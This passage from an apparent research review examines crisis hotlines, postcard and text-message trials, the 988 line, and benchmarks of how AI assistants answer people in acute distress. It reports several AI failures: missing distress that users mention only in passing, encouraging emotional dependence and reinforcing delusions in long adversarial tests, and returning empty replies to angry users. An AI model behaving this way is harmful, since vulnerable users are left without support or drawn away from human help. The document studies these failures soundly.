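The other possibility is that, by chance, the group without the hotline included more people who attempt suicide very often. Before the trial, that group had averaged 3.97 lifetime attempts, compared with 2.96 in the hotline group. The difference was not statistically significant, but Buronfosse and colleagues did not adjust for it. Self-injury without suicidal intent differed even more, averaging 0.90 incidents per person in the hotline group and 9.5 in the group without it. The published spread of those numbers implies that an incident picked at random from the group without the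 hotline would, on average, come from someone who recorded about 100. A handful of such people could produce most of the difference.

Buronfosse and colleagues also lost contact with 41.6% of the patients, about twice what they had expected, and analysed only those they could still reach. The patients who dropped out were similar in number and recorded characteristics across the two groups, but they may have left for different reasons. For example, a patient who felt let down by the hotline might not come back to report it. Patients knew whether they had access to the hotline and recorded their own attempts in a daily log. Emergency visits were about equally common in both groups, which is a little surprising if attempts really fell by two-thirds.

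Only 34% of patients with access to the line ever called it, but 52% thought about calling and 75% said that having it had helped them avoid harming themselves. The trial is the best evidence for offering help whenever a person asks for it, but someone should repeat it with better follow-up before anyone relies on it much.

### Contact that comes unasked

Scheduled contact reaches people without their having to decide that a night is bad enough to ring. In *Postcards from the EDge*, an Australian trial, Carter, Clover and colleagues sent eight postcards over a year to people whom a hospital had treated for self-harm. In *Postcard intervention for repeat self-harm*, Beautrais, Gibb and colleagues (2010) sent six in New Zealand, with a few lines saying they hoped things were going well and inviting the patient to write back. In *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention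 (SMS-SOS)*, Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024) replaced the cards with nine automated text messages, which expressed concern and encouraged patients to ring crisis services if they needed to.

These trials show much the same pattern as the French hotline:

| Help offered | Follow-up | Any repeat, with the help | Any repeat, without it | Repeat episodes per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
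| 24-hour hotline, France | 1 year | 28.9% | 30.6% | 65% fewer |
| Eight postcards, Australia | 5 years | 24.9% | 27.2% | 46% fewer |
| Six postcards, New Zealand (adjusted for earlier self-harm) | 1 year | 26.6% | 27.2% | 7% more (not significant) |
| Nine text messages, Australia | 2 years | 24.1% | 25.3% | 22% fewer |

In every row of the table, nearly the same share of people harmed themselves again whether or not they got the help. Where the help had a benefit, the people who harmed themselves again did so fewer times, similar to the effect of safety plans for people leaving jail.

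The New Zealand trial is a reason to be careful with that last column. Beautrais and colleagues planned to recruit 700 people but stopped at 327 after eight months because the postcards seemed to be working so well. Hospital staff had also been reluctant to recruit patients. Over the year, the postcard group made 57 repeat visits per 100 people, compared with 78 in the other group. But in the year before the trial, patients in the group without postcards had made about twice as many visits for self-harm on average, and the benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

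Random assignment evens out two groups on average, but in any one trial, a dozen people who come to hospital every month may not split evenly. This problem is less likely in the larger Australian trials, but still possible. Beautrais and colleagues note that the benefit in Carter's trial came almost entirely from women who had harmed themselves many times. Stevens and colleagues balanced their groups by whether patients had a history of self-harm, but this didn't distinguish patients with one earlier episode from those with 20.

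The way the text-message trial sought consent may also have biased its results. Staff asked only the patients chosen to receive the texts, and those who refused left the trial, while equally reluctant patients stayed in the usual-care group. If reluctant patients harm themselves more often, this would make the texts look more effective than they are. On the other hand, the first text came a month after the patient left hospital, and Stevens and colleagues cite research in which a third of repeat attempts happened within 30 days. An earlier message might have helped more.

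Scheduled contact probably prevents some repeat episodes. Stevens and colleagues cite a review in which three trials of postcards or letters together showed about a third fewer episodes. Across all kinds of brief contact, the share of people with any repeat episode also fell, but that drop could have been due to chance. They also mention a trial in the US military in which text messages had no significant effect. None of these trials compared scheduled contact directly with on-demand help, so they don't prove that scheduling is why postcards did better than the British card.

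### Crisis lines and 988

Researchers can hardly refuse help to randomly chosen callers to a public crisis line, so most evaluations compare people before and after the contact. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies, 16 of them on crisis help by phone or text, in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. People who talked to counsellors consistently ended the contact less distressed or less suicidal. In one study of an American chat service, 45% of suicidal users said they felt less suicidal by the end.

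Some people who contact crisis services would have felt better anyway, because people get in touch when they feel worst. The shortest estimate of how long severe suicidal desire lasts is 1.4 hours, which implies that about 30% of people would leave that state within half an hour without help. Most of the studies also stop when the contact ends, so they provide little evidence about the following week.

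The more useful studies compare different kinds of contact. Callers were less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed at the end of the call when the counsellor had taken a particular suicide intervention course. Volunteers did as well as paid staff. On a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to each other, 35% felt better afterwards, but 12% felt worse. Contact during a crisis doesn't always help, and the quality of the replies seems to matter.

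The United States has since run a much larger, non-randomised experiment. In July 2022 it replaced its ten-digit suicide prevention number with 988 and put more than $1.5 billion into the centres that answer. Yearly contacts rose from 3.7 million in 2022 to 6.5 million in 2024, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports more than 23 million contacts since launch.

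The most encouraging result comes from a research letter by Vishal Patel and colleagues, described in AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). They projected US suicide deaths from the trend before the 988 Lifeline launched, then compared the projection with actual deaths. Between July 2022 and December 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, 11% fewer than the 39,901 projected. England, which launched no such line, saw no similar fall.

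Patel and colleagues also compared states by growth in answered calls. In the ten states with the most growth (146%), deaths in this age group were 18.2% below projection, compared with 10.6% in the ten with the least (24%). AJMC describes this as a possible dose-response relationship, in which more use goes with fewer deaths. But the second group had about a sixth of the growth in calls and more than half of the shortfall in deaths. A straight line through these two points would put deaths about 9% below projection even in a state where calls didn't grow. Two points are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of the shortfall had other causes, or that the projection was too high.

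Patel told Harvard Gazette's *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (2026) that the effect looked slight across all ages, and that the large fall appeared when the team broke the data down by age. AlgoS raised the same problem with subgroup results, but there is a better reason for the split here, since younger people use 988 more. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, the mental health policy researcher Michiko Ueda-Ballmer says that states with more 988 use may also have been investing more in other kinds of suicide prevention.

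*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) uses the fact that, before 988, some states left far more of their crisis calls for other states to answer. If extra capacity saves lives, suicide deaths should have fallen most in those states once the funding arrived. The states did answer more of their own calls, but the study found no detectable fall in suicide deaths, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out even a modest one in the short run.

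Both results could be right. Hansen and colleagues compare states with each other, so they would miss any effect 988 had equally everywhere, such as giving people a number they can remember. A benefit confined to the young could also fail to show up in a total for all ages. But their study is the stronger test of the narrower question of whether answering more calls saves lives. National suicide deaths don't settle it either. After falling for two years, they rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026).

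### What the trials mean for the three views

Availability at any hour is, by itself, a weak argument for keeping the assistant in the conversation. The British card offered that too, and the researchers measured no benefit. People who want the assistant to stay can cite the psychologists in France and the relief that callers report on crisis lines, but trained people were answering in both cases.

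The card result also weakens the case for handover. Giving a distressed person a number to ring later is the weakest form of handover, and five in six patients never rang. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Better wording may not help much. In a Dutch randomised trial that Spahn and colleagues include, a website tried to reduce severely suicidal visitors' reluctance to contact a helpline. About 33% followed the link, compared with 36% of those who saw the standard message. These findings favour Whiteside's direct transfer over a number on a screen, although none of the trials tested one.

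A transfer also needs someone to receive it. 988 took 6.5 million contacts in 2024, or about 125,000 a week. If ChatGPT handed over a tenth of the 1.2 million people whom OpenAI flags each week for signs of suicidal planning or intent, crisis services worldwide would receive another 120,000 people a week. In Healthcare Innovation's *Most Mental Health Crisis Services Did Not Increase With 988 Launch*, RAND researchers report that, among the services behind the phone line, peer support grew after the launch, but walk-in psychiatric services declined significantly and mobile crisis teams declined slightly.

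Neither trial gives much support to the learning argument for slowing the assistant down, though neither is strong enough to refute it. The second row of the British table shows that patients with earlier self-harm did worse with the card, which is roughly what we'd expect if a doctor's attention rewards distress. But we'd also expect people to keep calling, and most callers rang once. The heaviest user made 16 contacts in six months. The French hotline is a harder test of the argument because it served the sort of patients for whom DBT therapists devised their rules about phone calls. Those patients had warm, skilled attention available at any hour for a year, and there is no sign that they harmed themselves more.

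These results may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for an AI assistant, which differs from a psychiatrist on call. Buronfosse and colleagues suspect that shame and the fear of disturbing someone kept patients from ringing, and an assistant removes most of both. In a survey that Ueda-Ballmer described to Scientific American, far more adults under 50 named generative AI than the 988 crisis line as a possible source of support. If the offer failed in Britain mainly because so few people used it, an assistant might do better.

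But an assistant's ease of use also makes any harm larger. Bad calls can't do much damage when 17% of people use the card, mostly once, but bad replies from an assistant could if people consult it every night. The dependence that the learning argument predicts would also have far more chance to develop than it had in 70 people. More also depends on what an assistant says, because it can't arrange a bed, change a prescription or see the patient in the morning, as a psychiatrist can.

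An assistant could, however, send follow-up messages, as the postcards did. The patients in the text-message trial knew that a machine was sending the texts and that they couldn't reply, and they still had fewer repeat episodes. With Jo's permission, an assistant could write to her at nine the next evening to ask how she was and whether she had spoken to her friend. AI companies are unusually well placed to test this. A trial would need 2,880 people to detect a fall from 20% to 16%, which is about one in 400 of those whom OpenAI flags in a week. Finding out what happened to them afterwards would be difficult and would require their consent and the cooperation of hospitals.

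## How AI assistants respond to people in acute distress

Jo may read dozens of an assistant's replies before morning, so their quality matters. In recent tests, AI models rarely wrote anything harmful to a person in crisis, and most recognised a crisis when the person described it openly. They were worse at offering ways to calm down, and several missed distress that people mentioned only in passing.

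*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reviews early tests, which usually gave a model a single message and checked the reply for harm. In one study, models replied inappropriately to at least 20% of messages describing common mental health symptoms, compared with 7% for human therapists. In another, models avoided answering high-risk questions about suicide directly, but their answers did not become more cautious as the risk increased.

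Models have improved since then. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes had trouble when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay.

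### How DistressBench scores a reply

For DistressBench, Rein and colleagues had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations. These cover 23 kinds of trouble, including planning a suicide attempt, grief, loneliness and uncontrolled anger. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the rest. For each conversation, a clinician settled on 6 to 20 criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid, and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. An AI model drafted most of these lists from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

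Three AI judges then decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns:

*S* = Σ *wᵢℓᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of a criterion, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose Jo's first message gets a reply that takes her seriously, sympathises and gives her the number of a crisis line, but does little else. With invented criteria and weights, the scoring might look like this:

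| What the clinician wants | Weight | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises that she may be having suicidal thoughts | 20 | Yes |
| Gives her a crisis line she can contact now | 18 | Yes |
| Suggests something that might calm her | 16 | No |
| Encourages her to contact someone she trusts tonight | 14 | No |
| Responds warmly to the break-up | 12 | Yes |
| Suggests nothing harmful | 10 | Yes |
| Doesn't shame or lecture her | 6 | Yes |
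| Explains that it isn't a clinician | 4 | No |

The reply gets 66 of the 100 weighted points, or 66%. Two lines about slow breathing would have raised its score to 82%.

Rein and colleagues ran 25 models through all 718 conversations three times each. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Reference replies that clinicians had written or edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria while they worked and the models couldn't. The best model met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations and the median model in 2.3%.

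The scores vary greatly with what the criteria ask for:

| Kind of criterion | Median model | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to the right help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explaining that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

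Models score highest on avoiding what they should not do. The last row is the least worrying, because the drafting model put such a criterion on every list by default and the clinicians then cut its share of the weight to about 5%. The low score for de-escalation is more serious. In this test, de-escalation means suggesting practical steps that might reduce the person's distress, and the median model left out more than half of what the clinicians wanted, by weight. The best model reached 74.6%, so current technology can do better than the median.

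The models seem able to take most of the steps they miss. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, each containing the model's own reply and one that met a criterion it had missed. The models could usually pick out the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but they usually picked their own when asked only which was the better message to send. That combination accounted for 85% of the weight that the models had lost. Their preference was partly about style, since they chose the alternative more often when another model had written it. The result still suggests that companies could train or instruct their models to include many of these steps.

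*Risk and Refusal* (2026) supports this, at least for an older OpenAI model replying to Reddit posts about suicidal thoughts. An AI judge flagged inattention in 37.7% of the model's ordinary replies, but in only 1.2% when researchers gave the model guidance on how to respond. When they gave it only a label classifying the post, the figure rose to 55.1%. Better risk detection might therefore do little for users, or even make replies worse, unless the model is also told how to respond.

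### Recognising a crisis but leaving out a step

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had asked for. The figure was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. In these cases the model usually still offered some help. Jo's example reply would count as a failure because it gave her a crisis line but didn't mention her friend.

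Rein and colleagues checked by examining a random 200 of the conversations that failed in this way:

| What the model offered | Share of the 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Some route to human help during the conversation | 94.5% |
| A crisis line or emergency service during the conversation | 77.0% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| No route that was adequate for the danger | 8.0% |
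| No route at all | 5.5% |

Multiplying 5.5% by 35.3% gives about 2%, so in roughly one in 50 of the conversations where a model recognised the crisis, it never pointed the user towards another person or service. That is far better than the headline figure suggests. But if the same rate applied to the 1.2 million users a week that OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 23,000 of them would not be pointed towards other help. The real number could easily be much lower, because the clinicians wrote these conversations as tests and the rate combines strong and weak models.

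The scoring also counts only the last reply. Of the sampled conversations with several messages, 21% failed because the model didn't suggest human help at the end, even though it had done so earlier. People who favour handover would probably want the reminder, but a third mention of the crisis line may not help someone who already has the number and is halfway through a breathing exercise.

More troubling, the models did no better when the situation was more urgent. Average scores were 70.0% when the user was planning to do something harmful and 71.9% when they were already doing it. The clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, so the replies may well have differed despite the similar scores.

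### Longer conversations

On DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on average in conversations with several user messages and 74.2% in those with one. Their replies may get worse as a conversation goes on, and Peart and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. But the longer DistressBench conversations may also be harder or have more demanding criteria. Rein and colleagues tried to settle the question by asking clinicians to rate the safety of each reply, but dropped the analysis because the clinicians agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict.

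Judd and colleagues found that the model became much less likely to invite people to keep talking as a conversation went on. In their study, 43 clinicians and trainees added a new sign of suicide risk with each of seven messages, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. Only 14% of the model's 829 replies contained an invitation to keep talking. For a message about past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% when the message came first and 0.8% when it came seventh. The model also became more likely to name the risk in later replies. It named a particular service in 41% of its replies.

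This fits Torous's complaint, but the study can't show that the signs of risk caused the fall. Each message added both a sign of risk and another turn, so a model that invites less conversation as time goes on, regardless of risk, would produce the same figures.

Experts disagree on whether 14% is too low. Judd and colleagues treat it as evidence of withdrawal. Peart and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result, but write that 14% of replies "still encouraged the user to continue interacting", as if fewer would be better. The two readings match the disagreement between people who want the assistant to stay in the conversation and people who want it to hand the user over to human help, and a more accurate count wouldn't settle that disagreement.

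A conversation of three or seven messages is still short compared with a night like Jo's. DistressBench has a separate set of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long, in which trained testers tried to make Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behave badly. They succeeded in 18. The model kept agreeing with or validating the user when it should have stepped in in 15 conversations, encouraged emotional dependence in 10, and reinforced delusions in 10.

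These 20 conversations show that long exchanges can go badly wrong, but not how often they do. The testers were trying to cause failures, half of the conversations were about psychosis, and all of them used one inexpensive model. The testers labelled each conversation as a whole, so it is unclear when the trouble began. They also had no short conversations of their own for comparison. A fair test for Jo would use ordinary users, several models and a rating of each hour. It would probably be hard to carry out, because the clinicians failed to agree on single replies.

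### Distress mentioned in passing

Jo, who uses an assistant to plan dinners, might ask it to tidy up a message to her ex and add that she hasn't slept, without saying she is in crisis. Peart and colleagues studied a very similar situation. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write an everyday conversation of 21 user messages, with requests such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five remarks that pointed to depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For depression, the mildest version of one remark was "sorry slow, not sleeping well". None of the remarks alone amounted to a crisis.

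In some runs all five remarks came together in the 21st message. In others they came one at a time, the last of them in the 21st message. Two of the support workers had decided beforehand how strong the reply to that message should be, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. They expected almost the same response either way. Most of the models did not respond the same way:

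| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested any support, together | Suggested any support, spread out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

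The standard was strict, and in eight of the nine scenarios a gentle suggestion of support wasn't enough to meet it. Despite the 3% result, GPT-5.5 suggested some support in 71% of the conversations with scattered remarks. Grok 4.3 ignored distress more often, and 57% of its replies in these conversations didn't acknowledge it at all.

Peart and colleagues judged only the reply to the 21st message. A model that recognized the pattern at the 16th message and urged the user to see a doctor would still fail if it then just answered the remaining requests, which the scripted user would make regardless. Someone with a real user's history in front of them might reasonably do the same. This seems unlikely to explain all of the fall from 59% to 3%, but it could explain part of it.

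The two Claude models did best, but the judge was another Claude model. One of the researchers scored 80 replies without seeing how the remarks had been delivered, and agreed closely with the judge. The team turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and used no system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts), so people using the companies' own apps may get different replies.

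The same problem probably extends to suicide risk. In an earlier study that Peart and colleagues review, three assistants responded appropriately in 87.5% of cases when the signs of risk came in one prompt, and in 50.0% when they were spread over five messages. The single prompt also told the assistant to consider everything the user had said, so spreading out the signs may not explain the whole difference. In another study they review, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts and 51.9% of indirect ones.

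These results are a problem for all three views. An assistant that doesn't notice Jo's distress will improve the wording of her message without comforting her, suggesting that she text her friend or holding the message back.

### What the companies report

OpenAI's largest published improvement came in 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on difficult conversations drawn from real use, giving the share of replies that met the company's standards:

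| Subject | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Other mental health conversations | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

Human experts saw a smaller change. On difficult mental health conversations, they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, according to OpenAI. The automated failure rate in the table's second row fell by about 90%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the experts were comparing the new model with a different predecessor, but the automated score alone would overstate the improvement. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the experts disagreed with each other up to 29% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

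OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports further gains over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, including in conversations where signs of self-harm emerge only gradually and in tests of self-harm and emotional reliance with users under 18. OpenAI also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, which is aimed at the weakness that Peart and colleagues found. They tested GPT-5.5, which predates these changes, and haven't repeated the test on GPT-6.

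In most of its tests with difficult prompts, OpenAI mainly measures whether a reply breaks its own policies. DistressBench suggests that models are already good at that kind of restraint. A reply could pass OpenAI's test without giving Jo anything to do for the next ten minutes.

Anthropic's reported results are more mixed. Peart and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 handled 86% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic later found that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and says that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed this. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again found that the system prompt's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor on user wellbeing,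 but Anthropic notes that its replies were too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm.

If the system prompt affects the response this much, two people who type the same words to the same model may get different help. The model receives Anthropic's instructions on claude.ai, but in another company's app it receives that company's instructions, which may have been written for an unrelated task such as selling shoes.

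On DistressBench, an independent test, Google's three recent Gemini models scored between 66.9% and 68.9%, a little below the median and too close together to rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%. OpenAI has since released a newer generation of models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

### Anger, panic and repeated questions

Most of this evidence concerns suicide, but DistressBench also includes 37 conversations about uncontrolled anger, 40 about fear of death and 22 about acute emotional distress. The clearest result for angry users is an odd one. Claude Fable 5 sometimes returned no text at all, and Rein and colleagues counted where this happened:

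| Kind of conversation | Final replies that were empty |
| --- | --- |
| Escalating distress | 34.2% |
| Distress triggered by trauma | 20.7% |
| Uncontrolled anger | 15.3% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.8% |
| Suicide planning and preparation | 0.8% |
| All conversations | 7.5% |

The empty replies arrived in under three seconds, much faster than real ones, and often recurred in exactly the same places, which points to an automatic filter. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and users of the Claude app may never encounter it. The overall rate is probably too high, because one empty reply made another likely later in the same conversation. The rate fell to 1.7% with Fable 5.1.

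Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter reacted to hostility instead of danger. It may instead have been screening for threats to other people, since empty replies were also more common when the user was planning something (17.8%) than when they were only thinking about it (2.4%). Either way, the humiliated employee could have typed an angry message at midnight and received an empty reply. No supporter of slowing down has asked for that, and it would not help her as a cooling-off period, because nobody would have told her it was one.

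The automatic scoring also seems weakest when users are angry. When Rein and colleagues compared the AI judges with clinicians, the two agreed least on longer conversations with angry users under 18.

For panic and reassurance-seeking, the test measures the wrong thing, because none of its seven kinds of criterion rewards a reply for declining to reassure someone again. When the man with the healthy heart asks for the sixth time whether he is dying, a warm, thorough answer that again explains why a heart attack is unlikely could score well on compassion, and perhaps on de-escalation, since it would reduce his fear for a while. According to the learning argument, that answer would also help to keep the cycle going, so a model could score highly and still be bad for him. The scores are not evidence against the learning argument, because the test doesn't cover it.

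Newer tests cover a wider range of problems. *K-Bench* (2026) includes substance misuse and domestic violence as well as suicide and self-harm, and has clinicians rate whole conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test built with more than 80 licensed experts. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, which is closer to how Jo's evening started. Neither test establishes when an assistant should give an answer and when it should hold one back. A test for that would need to repeat the same question several times, with criteria that change as the repetition becomes obvious.

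### What the scores leave out

The users in DistressBench and in Peart's study follow a script. They become more upset even if the first reply would have calmed a real person, and they stay even if it would have driven a real person away. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but it means that the de-escalation score counts suggestions and can't show whether anyone's distress would have gone down. Some newer tests use simulated users who respond to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a set of these, designed to be adversarial. They are an improvement on a fixed script, but they have no physical signs of distress, such as a raised heart rate, that a reply could reduce.

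On DistressBench, longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43), since they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 dropped from first place to seventh. They think the adjustment goes too far, because including a crisis number and a plan for the night makes a reply longer.

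At a normal reading speed, 747 words take about three minutes. Jo's attention has narrowed and her hands are shaking, so she may not get past the first few lines. Whiteside's opening, which asks the person to get through the next ten minutes, is about as much as someone in that state can be expected to take in, but it would score badly on this test by itself. If a company trained its model to do well on the test, clinicians might admire the replies while people in high arousal only skimmed them.

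The AI judges are probably good enough for comparing models. They agreed with individual clinicians more often than the clinicians agreed with each other, and a second panel of judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. The second panel's scores were about 4.5 points lower on average, so a score of 71% is approximate. The differences in scores between kinds of criterion, including the models' weak results on de-escalation, also appeared with the second panel.

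A deeper difficulty is that clinicians don't share a standard for the judges to match. In a study that Peart and colleagues describe, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first and others engagement or cultural context. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of conversations with adolescents, clinicians still disagreed after two rounds of calibration. They disagreed partly about how far to probe for risk without raising worries that the young person hadn't mentioned, and more training for raters won't remove that kind of disagreement.

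Even a score that every clinician accepted might not identify the better reply. During calibration, Rein and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would send each reply. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and replies they wouldn't send met 58.2%. If one reply was picked from each group, the one a clinician would send scored higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The clinicians hardly agreed with each other about what to send, so this is weak evidence in either direction, but it suggests caution about treating a difference of a few points as a real difference in care.

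None of these evaluations followed anyone after the conversation, so they don't show whether a person felt calmer, phoned a friend, sent the message or was alive a month later. Replies that sound helpful might make no measurable difference, as with the British crisis card, or they might do more good than their scores suggest.

The tests are least informative about delay. DistressBench gives an empty reply a zero, which can change which model looks better. Fable 5.1 scored higher overall than Fable 5, but on the 668 conversations that both answered, Fable 5 did slightly better (74.9% against 72.6%). The rule makes sense for suicidal users, but it prevents the test from showing whether delay can help. If waiting 20 minutes for an answer helped an angry employee decide not to resign, or helped a man with OCD find out that his fear faded by itself, DistressBench would record a failure. Yet an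 immediate reply that kept either of them asking all night could score in the nineties.

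## Whether assistants lead people towards or away from other people

Whether assistants lead people towards or away from others depends on what those people would otherwise have done, which chat logs don't show. Suppose that Jo texts her friend at half past two, in words the assistant helped her find. Without the assistant, she might have rung the friend and talked for an hour, or she might have told nobody. Her conversation with the assistant would read the same in either case.

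### The net effect

Consider everyone who turns to an assistant in acute distress, and let *q* be the share who would have contacted another person that night without it. For a fraction *r* of these people, the assistant replaces the contact, because afterwards they feel calm enough, or tired enough, not to bother. The others would have contacted nobody, and the assistant leads a fraction *b* of them to a person. The change in the share of users who reach somebody is then:

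Δ = (1 − *q*)*b* − *qr*

All the shares in the table below are invented. In this example, the assistant replaces one in five contacts with other people (*r* = 20%) and leads one in ten of those who would otherwise have stayed silent to contact somebody (*b* = 10%).

| Would have contacted someone anyway (*q*) | Contacts replaced, per 100 users | New contacts, per 100 users | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
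| 20% | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| 33% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 4 | −8 |

The assistant behaves the same way in every row, and only its users differ. With these values, it adds more contacts than it replaces as long as fewer than a third of its users would have contacted someone anyway. In general, the break-even share is *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*). One product could therefore connect isolated people while cutting off well-connected ones, and an average over all users would hide both effects.

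The formula counts only contacts with other people. A man who would otherwise have spoken to nobody, and who talks to the assistant until morning, adds nothing to the total, however much it helped him. A text to a sister counts the same as an hour with a trained counsellor, and a call that Jo puts off until breakfast counts as lost.

The share of users who contact somebody after using an assistant equals *q* + Δ, so researchers who know that share can subtract *q* from it to get the net effect, Δ, without measuring *r* or *b*.

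### What 53 people did afterwards

In May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues asked people to describe their most memorable experience of turning to AI in a crisis, including why they did it and what they did next. A third (33%) had feared that other people would judge them, 32% had no professional or peer they could reach at the time, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. Some of those who could reach nobody had a regular therapist. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend who was himself the problem.

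Most often, people wanted to vent (44%). Others asked for advice (19%) or for information about symptoms (11%). Afterwards, 60% took a step that clinicians would recommend:

| What they did after talking to the AI | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Used a coping skill it had suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | 0% |

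Twenty people (about 38%) contacted another person. One called the AI a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to ring their therapist in the morning.

The net effect is 38% minus *q*, the share of these people who would have contacted someone without AI. If *q* is 10%, AI raised the share who did by 28 percentage points, and if *q* is 50%, AI lowered it by 12 points. The accounts fit both possibilities. Ajmani and colleagues asked whether people had considered other sources of support, but that doesn't show whether they would have contacted anyone. In the French hotline trial, many patients thought about calling and never did.

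Recruiting through Mental Health America probably raised both the 38% and *q*. People who read a mental health charity's website or newsletter have already shown some interest in getting help, so they are more likely than others to contact a therapist after a bad night, with or without AI. Someone whom an assistant had gradually drawn away from other people would be less likely to see the invitation, and someone who had died could not answer it. In addition, 79% of respondents were satisfied with the AI, and the experience they remembered best may have been one that ended well. These accounts show that people sometimes contact another person after talking to an assistant, but not how often the conversation is what led them to do so.

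Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest mostly advocates for particular communities. The experts generally saw turning to an AI as a way of seeking help, and wanted it to lead to contact with a person. One suggested that the assistant ask whether the user has "a place or person you can go to tomorrow for support". Another, who runs a support group for people with OCD, said that human contact is worth more because it is harder. The experts work in human support, so we would expect them to value it, but their advice is also more practical than just telling the user to call someone.

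### Who turns to an assistant when upset

Population surveys give a better idea of who the users are, and so of what they might have done without a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), one in ten of 5,119 US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support. One in five adults under 30 said the same (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

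Use is also growing quickly among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of those who had, 63% had told nobody about it. They may still have told someone about their distress. A teenager might tell her best friend all about a break-up but leave out the chatbot because it's embarrassing.

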